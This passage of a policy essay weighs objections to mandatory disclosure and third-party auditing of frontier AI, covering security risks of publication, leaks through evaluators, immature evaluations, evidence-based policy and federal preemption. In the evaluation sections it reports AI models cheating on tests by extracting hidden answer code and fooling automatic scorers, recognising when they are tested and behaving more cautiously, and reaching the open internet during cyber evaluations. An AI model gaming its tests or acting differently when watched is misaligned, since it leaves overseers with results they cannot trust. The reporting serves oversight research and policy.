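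- **Whether they can use it.** They may lack the skill, the money or some other piece of knowledge that they need.

Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". It may make little difference to a large state laboratory that doesn't need it or an amateur who can't understand it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, since every researcher could say so. They argue that a researcher should instead ask which decision would be best if the whole field made it.

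The value of disclosure to defenders also depends on whether they already know about the problem and how many people would start working on a solution. Most importantly, a good solution has to exist and be easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet this condition, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

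Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple fix short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks in every building.

Misuse of AI, like a flaw in a lock, is often hard to fix because it exploits social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from recognizing each other by voice. Software that detects fake speech might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to avoid detection. Publication may also help defenders less than attackers, because some defenders are large technology companies that could make the same discovery themselves.

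Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security. This is a good reason to be careful with research that makes misuse easier, but not a general case for secrecy, because they deliberately left out the other benefits of openness. They note that one of these benefits is letting outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which is necessary for holding the laboratories to account.

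Their doubts apply less to some of the dangers people now worry about. Defenders can patch software that an AI model attacks. Mozilla announced that it had used Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* in Tom's Hardware. The usual practice of reporting flaws privately and publishing later should work reasonably well here. Biological threats call for more caution, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and attackers could have a published method for years before any defense exists.

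Accidents are different because the main remedy is to fix the technology itself, as Shevlane and Dafoe note in an appendix. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a published finding can quickly reach nearly everyone who needs to act on it. For example, METR and Redwood reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to fool an automatic scorer. Other developers could use that report to check their own tests for the same behavior, while a criminal would learn little from it.

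### Which disclosures are dangerous

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, different parts of a publication help different attackers. A new scientific insight is most useful to highly skilled attackers, computer code to less skilled ones, and model weights to those who can't afford to train a model. The table applies the same reasoning to the information that reviewers and legislators commonly ask for. Its ratings are judgments about typical cases, since nobody has measured these effects.

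| Disclosure | Help to attackers | Reason | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | Almost none | A total shows how often something went wrong, but not how | A description of a fault that others could still exploit |
| Safety policies | Low | Attackers learn in general terms what the company watches for | The exact rules that trigger an alarm |
| Test results | Low to moderate | Malicious users learn which model is worth trying | Details of a weakness that the company hasn't fixed |
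| Test methods | Moderate, sometimes high | Attackers can reuse prompts that got past safeguards | Full test questions about weapons |
| Training details | High for rival developers and states, low for most criminals | Using them takes expertise and expensive computers | A method that makes a dangerous ability much cheaper |
| Model weights | Very high | Anyone with suitable computers can run the model and try to remove its safeguards | A more capable model |

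Developers already separate these kinds of information to some extent. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of critical flaws in the major browsers and operating systems, but it gave the model only to selected organizations. Attackers can't locate any of the flaws from that number, but publishing even a general result like this shows them that the model is worth stealing or using without permission.

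### Leaks through reviewers and through developers

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to the Bloomberg text quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company where they had done contract work evaluating the models. The group used Anthropic's naming habits to guess where Mythos was online. Those habits had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works for several AI developers.

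This is the closest known case to a leak through an outside evaluator. The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. They don't establish whether the contractor tested for safety or did more routine evaluation. The case still supports the leak argument, because a group with worse intentions could have used the same access to plan cyberattacks.

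Outside testers can also create danger without leaking anything. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic had identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models reached the open internet. A legislature that requires such tests should therefore set security standards for the people who run them.

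There is no clear public case of an outside safety evaluator leaking a model's weights or a developer's confidential findings. This is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe, because few have had enough access to leak either, and a company might keep quiet about a leak.

Developers have leaked information themselves. In 2025 an xAI employee accidentally published a digital key that gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of them apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. The security company GitGuardian warned the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet made public, according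 to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

Suppliers are another source of leaks. Surge AI, which hired workers to help improve Claude's answers, left a list of more than 120 approved websites and over 50 banned ones in an open online folder, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Anthropic said it hadn't known about the list. Developers evidently accept some risk of leaks when outside help is useful to their business. Brundage and colleagues write that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

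A leak by a reviewer can do harm even if the developer's own staff also leak, so the case for excluding reviewers depends on how much risk they add. If n people have access to something and each independently has a probability q of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 employees can read a document and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 18.1 percent. Adding ten reviewers who are each ten times as likely to leak would raise it to about 18.9 percent, which is a weak reason to exclude them.

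The result is very different when few people have access. If only 20 employees can copy the weights, the yearly risk of a leak would be 0.2 percent under the same assumptions, and adding the ten reviewers would raise it to about 1.2 percent, six times as much. A reviewer's computers may also be easier to hack than the developer's. The leak argument is therefore strong against giving reviewers copies of the weights, but weak against letting them read a safety policy that thousands of employees have already seen.

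A company can reduce the added risk by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting reviewers run tests there. It can also limit each reviewer's account to one model and close it when the job ends, which might have prevented the Mythos incident. Reuters reported that companies and evaluators were discussing whether employees should observe embedded evaluators, and whether to ban evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The ban would mostly protect companies from each other. Observation could deter theft, but it would also show the company which files the evaluators find suspicious.

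### How far the security argument reaches

Security is an excellent reason not to make developers publish the weights of their most dangerous models, and a good reason to keep detailed weapons tests and unfixed weaknesses out of public reports. It can also justify withholding training methods that would help a hostile state, but developers have such a strong commercial motive to keep these secret that someone independent should check the security claim. Reviewers can still examine all of this material under suitable protection.

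Developers should usually delay publishing test results or publish only a summary. A developer that finds a way around its safeguards could fix the problem before publishing the details, as software companies do. If it can't fix the problem, it could still report that the model failed a test and what the developer did in response, without describing the method. This would inform the public of the danger while giving attackers little help in exploiting it.

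The argument that disclosure helps attackers hardly applies to incident counts, general safety policies, or the names of outside testers and the amount of time they had. An incident report as short as the one Illinois requires doesn't have to include enough detail for anyone to repeat the accident. A company that wants to withhold such facts for security reasons should be able to explain to a regulator, in confidence, who could misuse them and how.

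The leak argument is weakest for developers that publish their weights. A company that gives everyone its model would struggle to justify keeping its safety policy secret because it is too dangerous to read, though it may still have good reason to keep weapons tests private.

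## Is the testing of AI systems too immature to mandate?

Reviewers who keep companies' secrets are still of little use without reliable methods. In 2024 a16z told California's legislators that auditors had no standard metrics for AI safety, and in 2025 the BSA called it premature to rely on third-party audits. Testing has improved since then, but the models have also improved, and some of the best evidence for this objection comes from 2026.

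### Why auditors may not be ready

Elevator inspectors know how much weight a cable has to hold, but nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI models, such as how often a model may deceive its users, or how much help it may give a would-be bomb maker, before it counts as unsafe. There is also no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026).

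Qualified auditors are also scarce, and developers compete to hire people with the same skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. Chiodo also thinks auditors mainly need to talk to staff, and said that giving them a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing.

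An unreliable audit can also do harm. Suppose an auditor tests whether a model can help someone design a virus, and the test fails to detect that it can. The developer announces that the model passed, and customers supervise it less closely than they would have without an audit.

### The trouble with current evaluations

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The time horizon is one sign of how close AI is to doing AI research by itself.

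The method needs tasks that are too hard for the model, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person that long.

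In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
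| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An independent tester therefore had to rely partly on the developer's own figures.

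Models can also tell when someone is testing them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user claimed to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to reason longer and answer more cautiously when the user claimed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person. Newer ones do not, according to Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, who told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

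If models behave better for testers than for customers, test results will make them look safer than they are. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this reveals problems only after they have begun.

Even good behavior can be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, which was fairly blatant. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR said ordinary testing before release can't determine whether that has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

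Other critics think the tests exaggerate what models can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in messy real work. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's results and finds that progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

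METR has since dealt with part of the problem. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

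### What weak tests imply

All this is a good reason not to trust a declaration that a model is safe, whether it comes from an auditor or the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the models in that family reaches the company's "High" danger threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI may have better tests than METR's, but outsiders can't know that unless someone independent examines them.

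A review of Anthropic later in 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders can add even with imperfect methods. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) reports METR's best estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

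Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the results show Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, because the range is wide and the figure describes a later month. But anyone who read only the company's statement would not have known how close the threshold might be. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so the public has to take METR's word for it.

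Many audits also require much less science than judging whether a model is safe. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that staff will test every model for hacking skills before release and that a named executive will approve the results. An auditor can check this without a theory of how AI works, by comparing the date of the test with the date of the release, looking for the executive's approval and asking the testers whether anyone put pressure on them. The Illinois audit consists mostly of checks like these.

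Such an audit can still mislead people, because a company could pass by running a useless test on schedule. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring auditors to list what they did not examine. METR did something similar in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

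Reviewers can also study what models have already done. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analyzing a developer's internal incidents and on whether the developer's training may be hiding signs of worse behavior. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its misbehavior may show up in logs of its everyday work, which auditors can't get from the public product.

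Supporters of a mandate also argue that standards develop through use. Financial auditing provides some evidence for this, since regulators worked out how to focus the Sarbanes-Oxley audits only after companies had started undergoing them. Those early audits were expensive, so the example also supports applying a mandate to a few large developers first.

Voluntary work can improve standards too. In November 2026 OpenAI published internal data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed it as a common yardstick for safety rules. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but objected that the measure ignores everything a model learns after its initial training, and that scores depend on how each company divides text into units. Critics can test the proposal against OpenAI's figures because OpenAI chose to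 publish them. A legal duty to publish would add comparable figures from companies that would rather not share theirs.

### How a law could preserve bad tests

The best reply to supporters of a mandate is that it may come before anyone knows which tests are good, and then keep bad ones in use. If a legislature had required special precautions in 2025 for any model with a time horizon above 16 hours, by May 2026 the law would have depended on measurements that METR called unreliable. In June, OpenAI's lawyers could have cited the 11-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its critics the 270-hour one. Developers would also have had a reason to train models to do badly on METR's tasks. Legislators may need years to amend a statute, even though METR can replace a task in weeks.

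Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, describes rules that quickly became outdated. On November 25, 2022, China issued rules requiring what it called "deep synthesis" services to label artificial content. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rules soon looked inadequate, and hardly anyone used their terminology. New Chinese rules on generative AI took effect the following August. The example supports the fear that early rules become outdated, but it also shows that a regulator can replace them within nine months, a speed the US Congress has rarely matched on technology.

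Experts struggle to keep up with AI even though they don't have to pass laws. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to update their international review of AI safety early because a yearly edition was too slow.

Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid audit standards turn into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a favorable opinion. A legislature could make the audit compulsory but leave the choice of tests to the supervisory nonprofit they propose, which could revise the tests much faster than a law can be amended. The nonprofit might still be slow or too close to the industry. Illinois avoids that problem only by letting each developer choose the tests.

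The immaturity argument is therefore strong against a law that names particular tests or requires an auditor to certify a model as safe. It does little to show that auditors can't check whether a company keeps its promises or that investigators can't study an accident.

### Waiting for more evidence

Some opponents argue more broadly that legislators should have good evidence of danger before they regulate at all. In his veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of a16z argued in December 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only after they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the danger it adds to that of other computer systems. Their concern is reasonable, because a rule against an imaginary danger wastes money and attention that people could spend on a real one.

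Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too strict a demand for evidence can stop anyone from getting it. They distinguish two kinds of regulation:

- Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is an example.
- Process regulation limits how they go about it. A requirement to print nutrition facts is an example.

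They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require reports and reviews now, because these help remove it. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

Their argument depends on the claim that waiting won't produce the missing evidence. One reason they give is that companies decide what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who report a design fault by email, because opposing lawyers could use the message in court. Finally, a good safety record may reflect luck. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully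 nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier to ignore warnings.

The Hugging Face incident supports them. If a legislator had asked in June 2026 for evidence that test environments were leaking, some of the best evidence would have been inside OpenAI. Its team made the discovery in May, but the company didn't disclose it until August.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the two kinds of regulation as cleanly separate. One of their 15 measures would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. A company with weaker precautions than its rivals could then lose a lawsuit, so it would have to change its practices as well as its documents.

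They also underestimate how much good evidence depends on good tests. An independent assessor who had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June could have given legislators three very different numbers. Incident reports are more dependable because they describe things that happened, but they leave out whatever the company's monitoring misses.

On cost, they argue that process rules are generally much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most burdensome work. They don't estimate the total cost of the 15 measures. If those developers keep their promises, a mandate will add less at their companies than the list of measures suggests.

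They may agree with some of the people they criticize more than they admit. They criticize an article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". But they concede in a footnote that the article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though without saying what regulators should do about them. Someone could want strong evidence before banning a model and still support most of the 15 measures.

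Opponents may also fear that reports collected now will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is for. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to want evidence-based policy, but it may not reassure a company that expects legislators to overreact to one alarming report.

### The comparison with tobacco

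Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI to what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook". They write that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies promoted biased research and insisted there was not yet enough evidence to act. To show how similar the language is, they print three quotations and ask readers to guess the sources. The quotations come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter on AI by Representative Lofgren and other members of Congress.

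This is an argument from analogy, so its strength depends on whether the similarities between the two cases are relevant to the conclusion. Several are relevant here: AI companies would bear the cost of regulation, hold much of the evidence about their products, and fund a large share of the research. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

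The tobacco and AI cases also differ in important ways. By 1965 researchers had compared death rates among large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, whereas the worst predicted harms of AI have not happened. The ozone layer is a closer match because scientists predicted the damage before they detected it, but their prediction was based on well-understood chemistry. The evidence of bad faith is also stronger for tobacco. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues present no such admission from anyone at an AI company. Tobacco companies also denied that their product was dangerous, while Dario Amodei warns the public about his and asks for mandatory tests.

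Similar wording proves very little, because someone who honestly finds the evidence thin will use much the same words as someone who wants it to stay thin. Lofgren is also a legislator, not an industry spokesperson. Casper and colleagues took their historical examples from disputes in which the danger turned out to be real. They would have to include false alarms to learn how often a demand for evidence is a trick.

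The comparison gives legislators a reason to ask companies which evidence would be enough and whether outsiders may collect it. If a company demands proof of danger but won't let anyone see its incident records, only the company can supply the evidence it is asking for. The comparison can't show that AI is dangerous or that any particular critic is insincere.

### What businesses tell regulators

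Researchers can also examine the evidence companies offer when the government asks for it. Natalie Hemmerich and colleagues did this for tobacco in 2017 and found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. In November 2026, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues published a similar study of AI, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

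Tran and colleagues collected public comments on 40 federal dockets, the files an agency opens when it proposes a rule or asks for information. The dockets came from ten agencies and held 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed duplicates, files without readable text and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. After checking a language model's accuracy against comments they had marked by hand, they used it to find every source that a comment cited. They then compared kinds of commenter, holding comment length constant.

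Businesses cited less than every other group except private individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment had nearly ten. Civil society groups cited more than twice as much as businesses, and trade associations about 1.7 times as much. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites.

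Tran and colleagues tested a theory called information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. If companies did this through public comments, businesses should have supplied more technical sources than other groups, but they supplied fewer. They also weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all commenters did so at least once, and of the 38 organizations that accounted for 55 percent of self-citations, only ten were businesses, while 13 were civil society groups. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies capture AI regulation through comments alone.

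It leaves open whether they do so by other means. Tran and colleagues point out that the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress. A company that can meet a regulator in person may not need to cite sources in its written comments. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the comments changed any official's mind.

Tran and colleagues add that the businesses' thin citations conflict with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. That is a fair criticism of any company that made such a call and then cited nothing. But their business category covers many kinds of companies, and they did not check which of them had asked for more evidence. They also counted citations, which are only one form of evidence. If a developer described its own unpublished test results at length without a link or footnote, the study would record no evidence,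 even though they might be what the regulator most needed to see.

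## Do voluntary measures, federal law or rules on use make review unnecessary?

Many people who oppose a particular audit or disclosure law accept its purpose. They say that companies already do enough voluntarily, that Congress should act instead of the states, or that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI models rather than the models themselves. Each argument relies on an alternative to the law, so legislators can test it by asking whether that alternative exists and whether it would achieve the same purpose.

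### What companies disclose by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed record of voluntary disclosure. It measures how much the public can find out about AI developers and their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

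The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. The paper gives both 43 and 46 for Anthropic. OpenAI's score fell 14 points in a year, and Meta's fell 29.

The researchers changed the test, so the fall in the average is not a like-for-like comparison. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others became stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised caution in comparing the scores for this reason. The drop in cooperation is better evidence of a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, but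 only 30 percent did in 2025. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its 2024 model but not the next one.

A company's total score is a poor measure of safety, because the index gives a point for disclosing water use, as it does for disclosing outside tests. The results on risk are more relevant to the debate over review. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM gave outsiders what they needed to repeat its risk tests.

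IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because IBM spent only about $10 million on the model and probably had fewer secrets that rivals would want. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency. If so, the public learns least about the companies least willing to disclose, and a law requiring disclosure would add the most information about those companies.

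However, the index is also some evidence that outsiders can get information without a law. When the researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new facts on about 17 indicators on average. Sixteen companies had also promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights, and earlier research found that 11 of them had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit some of these disclosures to the index.

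A legal duty doesn't guarantee disclosure either. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for the training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. By March 2026 they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They found five from other developers, including some small open-source teams, and thought four were good enough, so the work is evidently manageable. The duty had then applied for seven months, but the EU could not penalize anyone for breaking it until August. OpenAI had already published a summary under California's training-data law, which the state could enforce. The comparison suggests that a duty without penalties may produce little more disclosure than a request.

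### Pledges and the White House Accord

Companies have also made promises about what they will do if their models become dangerous. The best known was Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models improve. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 2026, removed the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

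The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so readers may discount its grades, but anyone can check the finding on pledges by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

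Anthropic had a serious reason for removing the pledge. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. Removing the pledge didn't rule out pausing, and in November the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. But its reason weakens the claim that voluntary measures are enough, because a rule that also bound its competitors would make the pledge much easier to keep.

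In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AP described as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It has still had some effect. In early December, the signatories agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month.

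A company that signed the accord agreed to outside review as one of its voluntary measures, so it can hardly argue that such measures make outside review unnecessary. It can only argue that the law need not require it. The difference would matter after a bad audit. An Illinois developer will have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, whereas the accord gives nobody a legal right to see the findings or to stop a company from dismissing its auditor.

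### Does voluntary practice adapt faster?

Defenders of voluntary measures can point out that companies change their practices much faster than legislators change laws. A company can start testing for a new danger within days of discovering it, while a statute can keep outdated tests in use for years. Voluntary rules also let companies try different methods and copy the ones that work.

Some evidence supports this view. Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and models used only inside the company. The pledges to embed outside evaluators came within days of the first proposal, faster than any legislature could have acted.

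However, the law probably caused some of this adaptation. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Wan and colleagues observe that the EU's Code of Practice specifically names manipulation, the risk that Google added. Companies that expect a mandate have a reason to improve before it arrives, and it is hard to know what they would have done without one.

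A company can also withdraw a pledge as quickly as it made it, and is most likely to do so when a competitor is catching up, which is when the pledge matters most. Legislators can keep much of this flexibility by copying Illinois, where companies may revise their own safety frameworks but an auditor checks that they follow them. Like the complaint about immature tests, the flexibility argument therefore counts mainly against laws that prescribe particular tests.

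### One federal rule instead of many state rules

A company that offers its model throughout the United States may have to follow the rules of every state that passes an AI law. Each law can have its own definitions, deadlines and reporting office. If five states required yearly audits against five different standards, the same engineers would have to answer much the same questions five times, and the public would gain little from the last four audits. A single federal audit would avoid this duplicated work.

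So far the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois duplicate one another more than they conflict. New York's law follows California's template, and Illinois borrowed some of California's wording. A developer can mostly comply with all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Congress would have a much stronger reason to step in if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's.

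Differences between states can benefit companies. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that the technology industry uses them to advance its own interests, for example by playing on local governments' wish to protect their economies. Wu also quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's remark that a state may serve as a "laboratory" for the rest of the country. Illinois could be one for AI audits. Its first audits of frontier developers will show how much such audits cost and what they uncover. If a federal law displaced them before they took place, nobody could compare companies' experience under different rules.

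Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade association CCIA, that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

The estimate thus assumes that state laws slow the adoption of AI, that preemption would speed it up again, that faster adoption would make the economy more productive, and that the government would collect tax on the gains. Each assumption is plausible, but a small change in the first would have a large effect on the total. Broadband Breakfast notes that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own and that the estimate is not independent.

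Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that frontier audits are too expensive. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated the effect of preempting state AI laws in general. An audit duty like the one in Illinois applies to a handful of very large companies, and may have no noticeable effect on a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool. And if Congress replaced the state laws with equally demanding federal ones, the country would save only the cost of duplication, which is much smaller than the cost of the duties themselves.

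### Preemption with and without a federal rule

Much of the campaign for a national approach has aimed to remove state laws without replacing them. In 2025, supporters of preemption put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to take it out. On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Neither the moratorium nor the order required developers to test a model or hire an auditor.

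In March 2026, the White House published a framework for federal legislation that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it and warned that an overly restrictive approach could lead to lawsuits. In May, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it might fragment regulation, but he signed it.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, came closer to a real exchange. Companies would accept federal duties, including audits, and in return Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Lawyers call this a ceiling, because no state may go further. In November, Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would replace the ceiling with a floor, so states could keep or pass stricter laws and only weaker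 ones would be overridden. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

A federal ceiling gives companies one set of rules, but only Congress could update it, so states could not correct a standard that turned out to be too weak. A federal floor protects people in states that have no AI law and lets other states experiment with stricter rules. Companies may still face several sets of rules, though, so those that mainly want uniformity may see little improvement. Congress could compromise by setting a single format and deadline for reports while letting states demand stronger safeguards.

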